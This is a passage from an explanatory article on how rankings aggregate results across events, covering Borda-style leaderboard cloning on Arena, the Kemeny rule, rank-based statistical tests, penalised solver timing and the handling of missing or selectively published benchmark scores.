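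More copies can overturn bigger leads. If b has k copies that always finish right behind it, b overtakes any rival that wins less than (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the events. One copy is enough to overtake a rival that wins 60% of the events, and ten are enough if the rival wins 90%.

Entering an extra candidate to help another is called strategic nomination by voting theorists, or cloning when the two candidates are similar. Kiribati, a Pacific island country, has used the Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented successful strategic nomination there.

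Arena's ratings share some of this weakness because the Bradley-Terry model is linked to the Borda count. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, added ten copies with the same results as the original, and refitted the ratings. The biggest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between 1 and 7 places, and the average was 2.7.

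If the Bradley-Terry model described the votes perfectly, the copies would not change the ratings, because the extra results would match its predictions. The copies help an AI model that does better against the copied opponent than the ratings predict. AI models just below a tight cluster were the easiest to move up, because a small rise in rating put them ahead of several rivals.

Fleisig and colleagues did all of this on stored data, using copies that reproduced the original results exactly. They didn't try it on a live leaderboard, where new votes would vary. They expect that shifting Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, would take many more added entries or votes.

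Ordinary entries have a similar but smaller effect. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, the remaining models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of this movement but not all of it. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also finds that removing one influential model can reorder much of a Bradley-Terry leaderboard. A site that retires old models may therefore change the order of current ones unintentionally.

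### Which repairs work?

An organiser can count each competitor's wins against a fixed panel instead of against everyone who enters. New entrants then can't change the order of existing competitors. The order of A and B still depends on the other competitors in the panel, as one would expect from Arrow's theorem, but developers can't choose those competitors once the panel is set.

The choice of panel can decide the result. If D alone is the panel in the six-event example, A beats it on six events, B on five and C on three. That gives the order A, B, C, the reverse of the order that the three produce among themselves. A panel also goes out of date. Once every new model beats every panel member on every task, the new models all tie at 100%. The organiser then has to replace the panel, which may change the order, though everybody can know the date of the replacement in advance.

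Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards refuse to accept large numbers of similar models at once. A cap on entries per developer would stop the simplest kind of cloning, but it would do less against copies submitted under other names. The most useful model to copy may also belong to another company, so the organiser would have to look for near-identical models among entries from all developers. A cap also can't stop a model entered in good faith, such as Llama-2, from changing the order of the others.

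**Steeper points.** The Pacific island country of Nauru gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Candidates there use the same tactics as in Kiribati, apparently with much less success. In the five-event example with c in the field, these points give a 3.67 and b 3.50, so one copy isn't enough to put b ahead. Two copies bring a and b level, and three put b ahead. A rival that wins at least two thirds of the events stays ahead however many copies enter, whereas under the Borda count it would have to win every event.

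Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to Bradley-Terry ratings by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With ten copies, the largest gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

**The Kemeny rule** picks the overall order that contradicts the fewest head-to-head results, counted event by event. With only A, B and C in the six-event example, the order C, B, A contradicts seven results: two between C and B, two between B and A, and three between C and A. Every other order contradicts at least nine. With D included, the rule picks C, B, A, D, so adding D doesn't change the order of the other three.

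Kondratev and colleagues report that, under standard assumptions, only the Kemeny rule guarantees that removing the top or bottom competitor in the final ranking leaves the order of the rest unchanged. Geometric scoring rules guarantee this only for a competitor that finishes first or last in every event, which is much rarer.

A competitor ranked between two others can still change their order. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a by the narrowest of the three majorities. The Kemeny rule ranks them a, b, c, which contradicts only the narrowest result. If b is then removed, c moves ahead of a.

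The rule is also hard to compute. Twelve competitors can be ordered in 479 million ways and twenty in more than two billion billion, and no known method finds the rule's ranking quickly in every case. Few spectators could check the result themselves, and the rule fails the merging test. It suits a leaderboard with a few dozen models and published code better than it suits a sport.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, proposes rankings that are locally stable, meaning that for every k, no more than about 1/k of the users prefer some model outside the top k to all the models inside it. Peyton Young used "local stability" for a different property, the Kemeny rule's protection against changes at the top and bottom.

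Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley-Terry order is a, b, c, d, e, f. A user who tries the top three will see a, b and c, but 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Putting f second would place everyone's favourite in the top two.

This definition protects large groups of users whose tastes differ from the majority's, but it doesn't prevent a new model from changing the order of two others. It does weaken one motive for cloning, since a near-copy of a model already in the top k adds little for any group of users, and the definition doesn't require that both be included.

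The method also needs more data, because the number of pairs of models each user has to compare grows roughly in proportion to k. Its proven guarantee is loose. For choosing a set of k models, the algorithm keeps the share of dissatisfied users below about 16/k, which is informative only when k is above 16, and the guarantee for full rankings is weaker by a constant factor. In experiments based on Arena data, the method's rankings did much better than the guarantee, while the standard Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes violated the condition.

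## What does a finishing place leave out?

A finishing place shows only how a result ranks against the other results on the same event. Adding a new system can therefore change the order of two others in the overall ranking. Places also can't show how large the margins were, whether the whole field has improved, or how much harm a bad result did.

### A hundredth can matter more than a whole unit

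In the six-event example, where lower scores are better, the places add up to 13 for A, 12 for B and 11 for C. Suppose A's score on event 4 drops from 0.02 to 0.009. A then passes B on that event, the totals become 12 for A and 13 for B, and A moves from third to second overall. A's sum of scores falls only from 16.72 to 16.709.

Lowering A's score on event 2 from 5 to 4.01 would be an improvement ninety times as large, but A would still be third there and every total would stay the same.

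A finishing place leaves out the size of the margin between systems. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) call this "magnitude-blindness" in *MARS*. An organiser can base the points for each place on typical margins, as Kondratev and colleagues do, but a close second and a distant second still earn the same number of points.

### Noise and near-ties

Small margins are also the most likely to come from luck. If two scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point each, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. When the true gap is smaller than that, the weaker model will often finish ahead.

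In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured a similar disturbance by ranking six language models twice, once on the judgements of paid crowd workers and once on those of screened experts. Changing the judges shifted a model's win rate by a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and the gap between two models by 2.6. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of swapping places. No model changed rank, but the gaps shrink when more models share the same range of win rates. Assuming evenly spaced models and independent shifts, Jha estimates the chance that at least one model changes rank at 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty.

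Noise affects averages too, but a tiny random gap between two scores can change a finishing place while barely changing an average. Suppose models X and Y are equally good on nine of ten tests, and X is 10 points better on the tenth. Each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. X wins the tenth test, and each model is equally likely to win each of the other nine. Adding up places puts X ahead half the time and Y ahead about a quarter of the time, and they tie about a quarter of the time. The mean score puts X ahead about 99% of the time.

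An evaluator can reduce this problem by counting small gaps as ties and giving each system half a point. If gaps under 3 points count as ties, X finishes ahead 87% of the time and Y less than 1% of the time.

However, ties then no longer carry over from pair to pair. If three models score 80, 82 and 84, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first, so the models have no consistent places on that test. Half points can still rank them, because they depend only on the head-to-head results. The models get 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points.

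*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns to classify data, on 14 datasets. Their average places were 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96, and a gap had to exceed 1.12 to be statistically significant at the 10% level. The version at 3.14 was therefore significantly worse than the two best, but the version at 2.89 was not significantly different from any of the others. Demšar argues that it makes no sense to say this version belongs to both groups, and that the only correct conclusion is that the data are insufficient to tell which. A gap that isn't significant leaves the order of two competitors uncertain and doesn't show that they are equal.

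Treating small gaps as ties can also discard good evidence. Demšar imagines two algorithms tested on 1,000 datasets, where one is better every time but never by a significant amount. If only significant wins count, the two tie, although nobody would attribute 1,000 wins out of 1,000 to luck. A threshold helped with X and Y because they really were equal on nine tests, but it does harm when small gaps keep favouring the same system. Running each test more times helps in both cases because it reduces the noise.

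### How many extra events do places require?

Statisticians measure the information lost in ranking by how many more events a test needs when it uses only places instead of scores. The Friedman test, which Milton Friedman introduced in 1937, checks whether competitors' average places differ by more than chance would explain. Analysis of variance does the same with scores. If the Friedman test has an efficiency of 0.8 relative to analysis of variance, it needs 100 events to detect a difference that analysis of variance can detect with 80.

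Van Elteren and Noether (1959), in *The asymptotic efficiency of the χ²-test for a balanced incomplete block design*, derived a formula for k competitors:

efficiency = 12k/(k + 1) × (σ ∫ f(x)² dx)²

Here f is the probability density of the noise and σ is its standard deviation. The integral appears because it determines how quickly a small advantage turns into better places. A competitor that is better than a rival by a small amount δ beats it with a probability of about

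1/2 + δ ∫ f(x)² dx

If the noise is normal, the integral equals 1/(2σ√π), and the efficiency becomes 3k/(π(k + 1)).

The table compares normal noise with two kinds that produce more extreme results. The column for the t-distribution uses a large-field value of 1.24 from *Smoothing-inspired lack-of-fit tests based on ranks* (2008).

| Competitors | Normal noise | t-distribution, 5 degrees of freedom | Double exponential noise |
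|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| Very many | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.50 |

When two competitors' scores have normal noise, counting wins takes 157 events to compare them as reliably as average scores do in 100. Using finishing places takes about 115 events with ten competitors and about 105 with very many. Places lose less information in a large field because the number of rivals that finish between two competitors is a better guide to the margin between them.

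When noise is heavy-tailed, finishing places can be a better choice than scores because they limit how much one extreme result can affect the ranking. With noise from this t-distribution, places are more efficient than scores when there are five or more competitors.

Van Elteren and Noether also extend the formula to events with different amounts of noise. Suppose the true gap between two competitors is the same on every event, and the noise is normally distributed but ten times as large on half the events as on the other half. Counting wins is then nearly ten times as efficient as taking a plain average. An evaluator who knew which events were noisy could give them less weight, and the weighted average would be more efficient than counting wins.

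These efficiencies hold for many events and small true differences, so they are only a guide for a benchmark with a dozen tasks. *A comparison of the F-test, Friedman's test, and several aligned rank tests* (O'Gorman, 2001) found in simulations that the Friedman test was weak compared with aligned rank tests when there were six or fewer competitors. Aligned rank tests subtract each event's average and then rank the results from all events together, which preserves some information about margins. In practice the loss may be small. Demšar reports that Friedman compared his test with analysis of variance on 56 real problems. In two of them, only analysis of variance found a significant difference, and in four, only the Friedman test did.

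### Testing differences between average places

Demšar's paper helped to make average places a standard way of comparing machine-learning algorithms. It recommends the Friedman test, followed by the Nemenyi test to find out which algorithms differ. Under the Nemenyi test, two of k algorithms differ significantly over N datasets if their average places are at least this far apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

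The value of q depends on k and the chosen significance level. For the four versions of C4.5 at the 5% level, the critical difference is 1.25. The average ranks of the best and worst versions were 1.18 apart, so the test found no significant difference between any two versions.

For comparing just two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the margins by size and adds up the ranks on each side. In the six-event example, the margins between A and C, from smallest to largest, are 0.01 for A, 0.2 and 0.3 for C, 1 for A, 2 for C and 5 for A. A gets 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 and C gets 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. This puts A narrowly ahead, whereas C led on places and A led comfortably on total score. The largest margin counts six times as much as the smallest, instead of 500 times. The result still depends on the units, since dividing the event 3 scores by ten puts C ahead by 11 to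 10.

Demšar compared these tests by repeatedly drawing ten datasets from a collection of forty. In almost all cases, the Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test, which uses the full margins. The sign test, which counts only wins, was much weaker than either. Finding more differences doesn't prove a test is right. Demšar warns that there is no neutral correct answer, because the tests rest on different assumptions about which margins are comparable.

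Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that when a test compares two algorithms by average place, the result depends partly on which other algorithms are included. In one of their examples, A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, while B does the reverse, so their average scores are equal. But when three more algorithms are added, A's average place is 4 and B's is 2.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the 1.4 required for significance, so A and B count as significantly different.

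Other algorithms can also hide a real difference. In a second example, B is better than A by one and a half standard deviations, and three other algorithms are far better than both. Over 20 datasets, a sign test on A and B alone detects the difference 94% of the time, but the test on average places detects it only 4.6% of the time. The three strong algorithms almost always beat both A and B, so they add nothing to the gap between A's and B's average places. But raising the number of algorithms from 2 to 5 multiplies the gap required for significance by √5. The efficiency gains in a large field therefore depend on rivals of similar ability, as van Elteren and Noether's calculation assumes.

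The problem also occurs with real results. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven algorithms on 54 datasets and compared two of them, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, within each of the ten sets of four algorithms that include both. The test found a significant difference between the two in seven of the ten sets. The Wilcoxon test gives the same result for a pair whichever other algorithms are included, and Benavoli and colleagues recommend using it or the sign test instead.

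Tests on average places stayed in wide use. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) replaced the usual approximations with exact probabilities, which matters most when an evaluator makes many comparisons and needs very small p-values. Even with exact probabilities, the result for A and B still depends on the other systems being ranked.

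### Progress over time

The average place in a field of n is always (n + 1)/2, however good or bad the competitors are. If every system's scores in the six-event example were halved, the places would still add up to 13, 12 and 11. For the same reason, athletics can have world records for times but not for finishing places.

A leaderboard can keep old models in its ranking so that new models show progress by beating them, but this stops working once the new models beat the old ones on every test. The old models' average places also get worse as new models overtake them, even though their performance hasn't changed.

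Epoch AI's index can show progress because it fits models and benchmarks to one fixed scale. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. According to a data insight it published that September, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points are worth a little over four months of progress. A ranking by places would show only that a new model had come first. (The scale can connect old and new models only through benchmarks that overlap enough to link them, so it relies on the fitted model in a way that a simple count of wins doesn't.)

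### Rare but costly failures

A competitor can win most events by tiny margins and fail badly on the rest. Rajabinasab and colleagues construct an example with three methods and 40 datasets. The table adds average places and mean scores to their example.

| Method | Score on 30 datasets | Score on the other 10 | Average place | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8499 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.862 |
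| B | 0.8500 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.7500 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.750 |

B comes first by finishing places and last by mean score. It wins thirty times by only 0.0001 each, and it loses at most two places in each of its ten failures.

Their remedy, MARS, multiplies each place by a weight that grows as a score gets closer to the worst one on that dataset. This puts A ahead of B, with 1.75 against 1.88 (lower is better). But the weights depend heavily on which methods are compared. On the ten datasets where B fails, its weighted place is 4.5. If a fourth method joined and scored 0 on those datasets, B's weighted place would rise to 18, even though its score and its third place would stay the same.

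A mean reflects a harmful failure only if the scores measure the harm. Rajabinasab and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where a system may be slightly better on common cases but miss a rare, life-threatening disease. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, missing every case lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which a small advantage on common cases can outweigh. Using accuracy margins instead of finishing places doesn't solve this, so the evaluator has to score the harm directly or set a minimum standard for such cases that no other result can offset.

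### How far can the winner fall short?

Voting theorists use *distortion* to measure how much total value a rule can lose by using only rankings. A winner's distortion is the best candidate's total value divided by the winner's, in the worst case among all values that fit the ballots. A distortion of 3 means that another candidate could be worth three times as much to the voters in total. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of this research, traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein.

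If voters' values can be anything, you can learn very little about total value from rankings, as *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains. One voter may care a million times as much as all the others. Researchers therefore often assume that each voter's values add up to 1, or that they run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. The second assumption has the same effect as min-max scaling on a benchmark.

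Even with that scaling, a Borda winner can be far from the best. Take three models and 101 tests on which higher scores are better:

| Number of tests | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Borda score | 102 | 101 | 100 |
| Total score | 2 | 50.5 | 50 |

X wins the Borda count because it is nearly always second, but its scores are nearly always close to the worst. Y's total score is about 25 times X's, and this ratio can grow without limit if we add more tests of the first two kinds and make X's scores smaller.

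Guarantees are possible if the values behave like distances. Voters and candidates are then points in a space, and the aim is to choose a winner whose total distance from the voters is low. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) lists the known limits. The best rule that doesn't use chance guarantees a total distance of at most three times the minimum, and the Copeland rule guarantees at most five times. For the best rule that may use a lottery, the factor is somewhere between 2.112 and 2.753. The Borda count uses only head-to-head counts and no chance, and no rule of that kind can guarantee a factor below 3.112.

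Distances help because if one voter is much closer to A than to B, no other voter can be very close to both. If one voter is 3 units closer to A than to B, then A and B are at least 3 units apart, so every other voter's distances to the two add up to at least 3. Benchmark scores needn't follow this rule. In the six-event example, A beats B by 3 on event 3, but their scores on event 4 add up to only 0.03, so the guarantees don't apply.

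Distortion describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) studies average losses under random rankings, and considers rules that may also ask voters how much they value particular candidates. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) defines an instance-optimal rule, which chooses the winner, or a lottery between candidates, with the smallest worst-case loss for the ballots actually cast. An organiser who has already measured the scores can calculate the actual loss instead.

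### Whether the margins share a unit

A total is worth maximising only if its units mean the same thing on every test. Rajabinasab and colleagues, who want margins to count, concede that performance gaps on different datasets may not be comparable. Demšar goes further and calls averages of incomparable scores meaningless. Gordienko and colleagues point out that some criteria, such as how easy a model is to interpret, may let evaluators put models in order but not meaningfully measure the differences between them. For such criteria, a finishing place leaves out no information that the evaluator could have used.

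In a race timed in hours, by contrast, the improvement that moved A from third to second would be only 40 seconds, and ignoring its size would lose meaningful information. Demšar also accepts averaging when the problems are closely related, such as predicting the same disease from several hospitals' records.

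## What happens when a competitor does not finish or was never tested?

Most of the methods so far need a result for every competitor on every event, but real tables of results have gaps. A program may have run out of time on a problem, or nobody may have run it on that problem. A failed attempt is evidence that the program is bad at such problems, whereas a missing test may not be evidence about the program at all.

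### Penalised running time

In contests between automated solvers, many attempts fail. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, or proves that none exist. The organisers run every solver on the same problems and time it, so a solver that reaches the time limit on a problem has no finishing time to add to its total.

*Penalised average running time* (PAR) fills the gap with a multiple of the time limit. If the limit is T and the multiple is k, then

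total = running time on solved problems + k × T × number of unsolved problems

The SAT Competition's main track, for problems in pure logic, has a time limit of 5,000 seconds, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. It uses PAR-2, which counts each unsolved problem as twice the limit, or 10,000 seconds. The lowest total wins, and dividing the total by the number of problems gives the average.

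When an unsolved problem is counted as a multiple of the time limit, the choice of multiple can decide the winner. Suppose solvers X and Y attempt ten problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds. X solves eight in 50 seconds each, and Y solves the same eight and one more in 300 seconds each. If an unsolved problem counts as twice the limit, X wins with a total of 4,400 seconds to Y's 4,700. If it counts as ten times the limit, Y wins with 12,700 seconds to X's 20,400.

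| An unsolved problem counts as | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × the limit | 2,400 | 3,700 | X |
| 2 × the limit | 4,400 | 4,700 | X |
| 3 × the limit | 6,400 | 5,700 | Y |
| 10 × the limit | 20,400 | 12,700 | Y |

The winner changes at a multiple of 2.3. The results can't show which multiple is right, because nobody knows how much longer X would have needed. The choice depends on how much worse a failure is than a slow answer.

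If the multiple is larger than the number of problems, the solver that solves the most always wins, and time only breaks ties. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, used that order for its main ranking until this year, when it switched to PAR-2. Slides from the SAT Competition (2025) give a reason for choosing PAR-2, which is that it favours faster solvers and doesn't only count solved problems.

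The switch affected several places in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition's ranking for linear optimisation, which had 585 problems with a one-hour limit on each. UWrMaxSat-SCIP 2.0.4 solved 348 problems and came second, while a hybrid solver solved 354 and came sixth. Ranked by number solved, the hybrid would have been second and UWrMaxSat-SCIP fourth, with Local-PB first either way. Their totals imply that UWrMaxSat-SCIP took about 149 seconds on an average solved problem and the hybrid about 703. The hybrid would move ahead of UWrMaxSat-SCIP if each unsolved problem counted as more than 9.1 times the time limit.

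A wrong answer is worse than no answer, because a user may rely on it. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, rank solvers in each division by fewest errors, then most problems solved, then least time. Their overall ranking gives a solver up to 1 point per division, before weighting for size, but takes away 2 points if it makes any error there. If a solver would otherwise solve every problem in a division, entering that division therefore raises its expected score only if its chance of an error there is below one third.

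### Placing failures last

An organiser who ranks by places can put every solver that fails in joint last place. X then beats Y on eight problems, Y beats X on one, and they tie on the problem that neither solved. X wins easily, whatever the time limit, because with only two solvers, failing hurts a solver's score no more than finishing a second behind the other.

Coming last worsens a solver's average place much more in a large field. Among 50 solvers, one that comes first on 88% of the problems and last on the rest has an average place of 6.9, worse than one that always comes sixth. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes a similar effect on TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. An imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset took first place by average rank when it was added to the leaderboard. Ranking failures last therefore makes the penalty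 for a failure depend on the number of entrants, whereas under PAR the organiser chooses it.

### The MiniZinc rule

The MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for solvers of scheduling, routing and similar problems, combines places with margins. Under the rules that MiniZinc (2026) published for this year's contest, solvers attempt 100 problems with 20 minutes for each. Every problem acts as a voter, and the scoring compares each pair of solvers on it:

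- The solver with the better answer gets 1 point and the other gets 0.
- If the answers are equally good, a solver that took time t against a rival's time t′ gets t′/(t + t′) points.
- A solver with no answer gets 0, even against another solver with no answer.

A system's answer counts as better than a rival's if the rival gave none, if only the system's answer comes with a proof that no better solution exists, or if the system found a better solution.

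If two solvers reach equally good answers in 10 and 30 seconds, the faster gets 30/40 = 0.75 points and the slower gets 0.25. Times of 100 and 300 seconds give the same split. The rule reflects how much faster a solver was, but no margin can earn more than one point. Under this rule, X would beat Y by 6.86 points to 2.14, a smaller lead than its eight wins to one.

The size of the margin affects the score only when solvers are compared on time. If neither of two solvers has proved its delivery route to be the shortest, the one with the shorter route gets the full point, even if its route is only one metre shorter and took 19 minutes longer to find. Rounding can also distort comparisons between very short times, because the rules round times down to whole seconds. A solver that takes 0.9 seconds gets the full point against one that takes 1.1, because the formula treats their times as 0 and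 1.

When two solvers that both fail a problem get no points, hard problems count for more, just as hard test questions do when ties earn no points. As in any count of wins, a solver's score also depends on which other solvers compete. MiniZinc lists 14 systems that couldn't win prizes in 2026 but still affected the scores.

### Problems outside a solver's scope

Some solvers can't handle certain kinds of problem. Winterer and colleagues don't run a solver on formula types it doesn't support. They score it as if it had answered "unknown". The Pseudo-Boolean Competition also counts unsupported problems as unsolved. One entrant, DivingFalconSolver, supported only 9 of the 585 linear optimisation problems, so a ranking restricted to problems that every solver supported would have used at most 9.

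Counting missing results as failures is reasonable in a contest for general-purpose solvers, but it would be unfair if the test made no sense for the competitor. *HandWorldBench* (2026) tests AI models that simulate scenes involving hands. It gives a model zero if the model produces no usable output on a case that applies to it, but leaves out metrics that can't apply, using the same exclusion rule for every model.

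### Averaging whatever results exist

AI leaderboards often have missing scores because nobody ran the model on that test. Running it may have cost too much, or the developer may not have given outsiders access to the model. Averaging only the available scores favors models that took easier tests. If P scores 90 on an easy benchmark and 50 on a hard one, its average is 70. If Q scores 85 on the easy one and never takes the hard one, its average is 85, although P beat it on the only test they shared.

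Using finishing places doesn't solve the problem of missing results, because what a place means depends on how many models were tested. Third out of three is last, while third out of thirty means beating 27 rivals, yet both count as 3 in an average place. Using the share of rivals beaten instead (0% and 93% here) corrects for the number of rivals but not their strength, so a model can still do well if it faces only weak rivals.

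If few models have missing results, an evaluator can drop them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that 181 of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked complete results. Kearns removed those models because the gaps had no apparent connection with a model's size, publication date or overall performance.

Leaving out systems or tasks with missing scores doesn't work when most models have gaps. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) took the scores of ten systems on four groups of tasks from XTREME and deleted 18 of the 40 at random. Only two systems still had all four scores, and no group of tasks had scores for all ten systems.

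### Filling the gaps with every possible ranking

Himmi and colleagues adapt the Borda count to tables with missing results. For each task, they consider every complete ranking that agrees with the known results, treat all of them as equally likely, and average the points. Suppose a beat b and nobody tested c. The possible rankings are c, a, b; a, c, b; and a, b, c. If first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and third earns 0, then a averages 5/3 points, c averages 1 and b averages 1/3.

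The averages follow a simple formula. If k of n systems took the test, the system in place r among them has an expected place of

r(n + 1)/(k + 1)

An untested system in a field of n has an expected place of (n + 1)/2, the middle of the field. In a field of 30, a system that finished third of the three tested has an expected place of about 23rd, while one that finished third of 29 has an expected place of 3.1. The table compares this method with a plain average of the available scores for some of the XTREME systems.

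| System | Scores available | Average of available scores | Rank by that average | Rank by Himmi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 3 of 4 | 86.8 | 3 | 1 |
| M3 | 4 of 4 | 83.1 | 6 (tied) | 2 |
| M7 | 1 of 4 | 92.6 | 1 | 5 |
| M5 | 0 of 4 | – | 10 | 6 |
| M4 | 1 of 4 | 88.3 | 2 | 7 |
| M9 | 3 of 4 | 83.9 | 5 | 10 |

M7 ranked first by average score because its only score was for sentence retrieval, where all the scores were high, even though it came third of the six systems tested on that task. The Borda method moves it to fifth, which seems more sensible. But it also puts M5, which has no scores, above four systems that have some.

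Himmi and colleagues tested their method by deleting scores at random from several benchmarks and comparing the new rankings with those from the complete data. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, the correlation between the method's new ranking and its complete ranking was more than 0.1 higher than the same correlation for the plain average. The method is therefore more stable than averaging the remaining scores, but that is a weak baseline, and they didn't compare it with an average that first adjusts for the difficulty of each task.

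### Fitting a model to the results that exist

Another approach uses only the known results but accounts for which rivals each system faced. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) treats every test question as a voter and fits a Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. Each system has a strength, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total strength of the systems being ranked. The same rule then picks second place from the rest, and so on.

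If a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the probability of the order a, b, c is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. If nobody tested c on a question, c's strength is left out of the calculation and a beats b with probability 4/6, so there is no need to make up a place for the untested model.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the fitted rankings with the order by mean score on four leaderboards, then removed measurements at random. The rankings stayed about as close to the mean-score order even after they removed 95% of the measurements. This is less surprising when a benchmark has many questions. With 20,000 questions, each model would still have about 1,000 results, whereas a model with nine benchmark scores would have none or one.

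A stable ranking can still be far from the reference order. Before any removal, the Kendall correlation with the mean-score order was 0.99 on the Open LLM Leaderboard but only 0.64 on LMMs-Eval, a less complete benchmark for models that handle images. The Borda count's correlation on LMMs-Eval was far lower, at 0.08. The reference order is weak because it is itself an average of scores, but Ghosh and colleagues note that no other ground truth is available for real data.

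### When developers choose what to publish

Both tests deleted results at random, so a missing result contained no information about the model. Himmi and colleagues' method assumes the same, treating every possible place for an untested system as equally likely. The Plackett-Luce fit can account for whether a model met strong or weak rivals, but it still assumes that the observed results are typical of how the model performs against those rivals.

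Developers who choose which results to publish violate both assumptions. Suppose a model is as good as its rivals on average, but its lead over them is normally distributed across benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If its developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best five, the model will appear about 7 points better than its rivals. Running more benchmarks doesn't remove this error if the developer still publishes only the better half.

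Each way of handling gaps gives developers a different reason to hide results:

| Treatment of a missing result | When hiding a result helps |
|---|---|
| Average the available scores | When the score is below the model's average |
| Himmi and colleagues' Borda count | When the model came in the lower half of those tested |
| Plackett-Luce model | When the model did worse than its fitted strength predicts |
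| Count it as zero or last place | Never |

In the XTREME example, M9 came last with three scores. If its developer had withheld all three, it would have tied for fourth.

Correcting for unreported scores afterwards is difficult. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried a standard statistical correction on published results from the website Papers with Code, modelling the decision to report a score together with the score. The fit failed in 8 of 13 cases, and the other five gave conflicting directions for the bias. A reliable correction would need a variable that affects whether authors report a result but not how well the system performs, such as a page limit.

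Gaps in published results can also make rankings less predictive, even with no sign that anyone left results out deliberately. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) copied the pattern of these gaps onto BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and used the remaining scores to predict how models would rank on other tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Shuffling which tasks were missing gave a similar result, so the loss may come mainly from the number of gaps.

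Counting every missing result as a failure removes the incentive to hide results, but it penalises developers who can't afford a test and old models that nobody has run on a new benchmark. Having the organiser run every test, as in the solver contests, avoids this conflict, although developers can still decide whether to enter.
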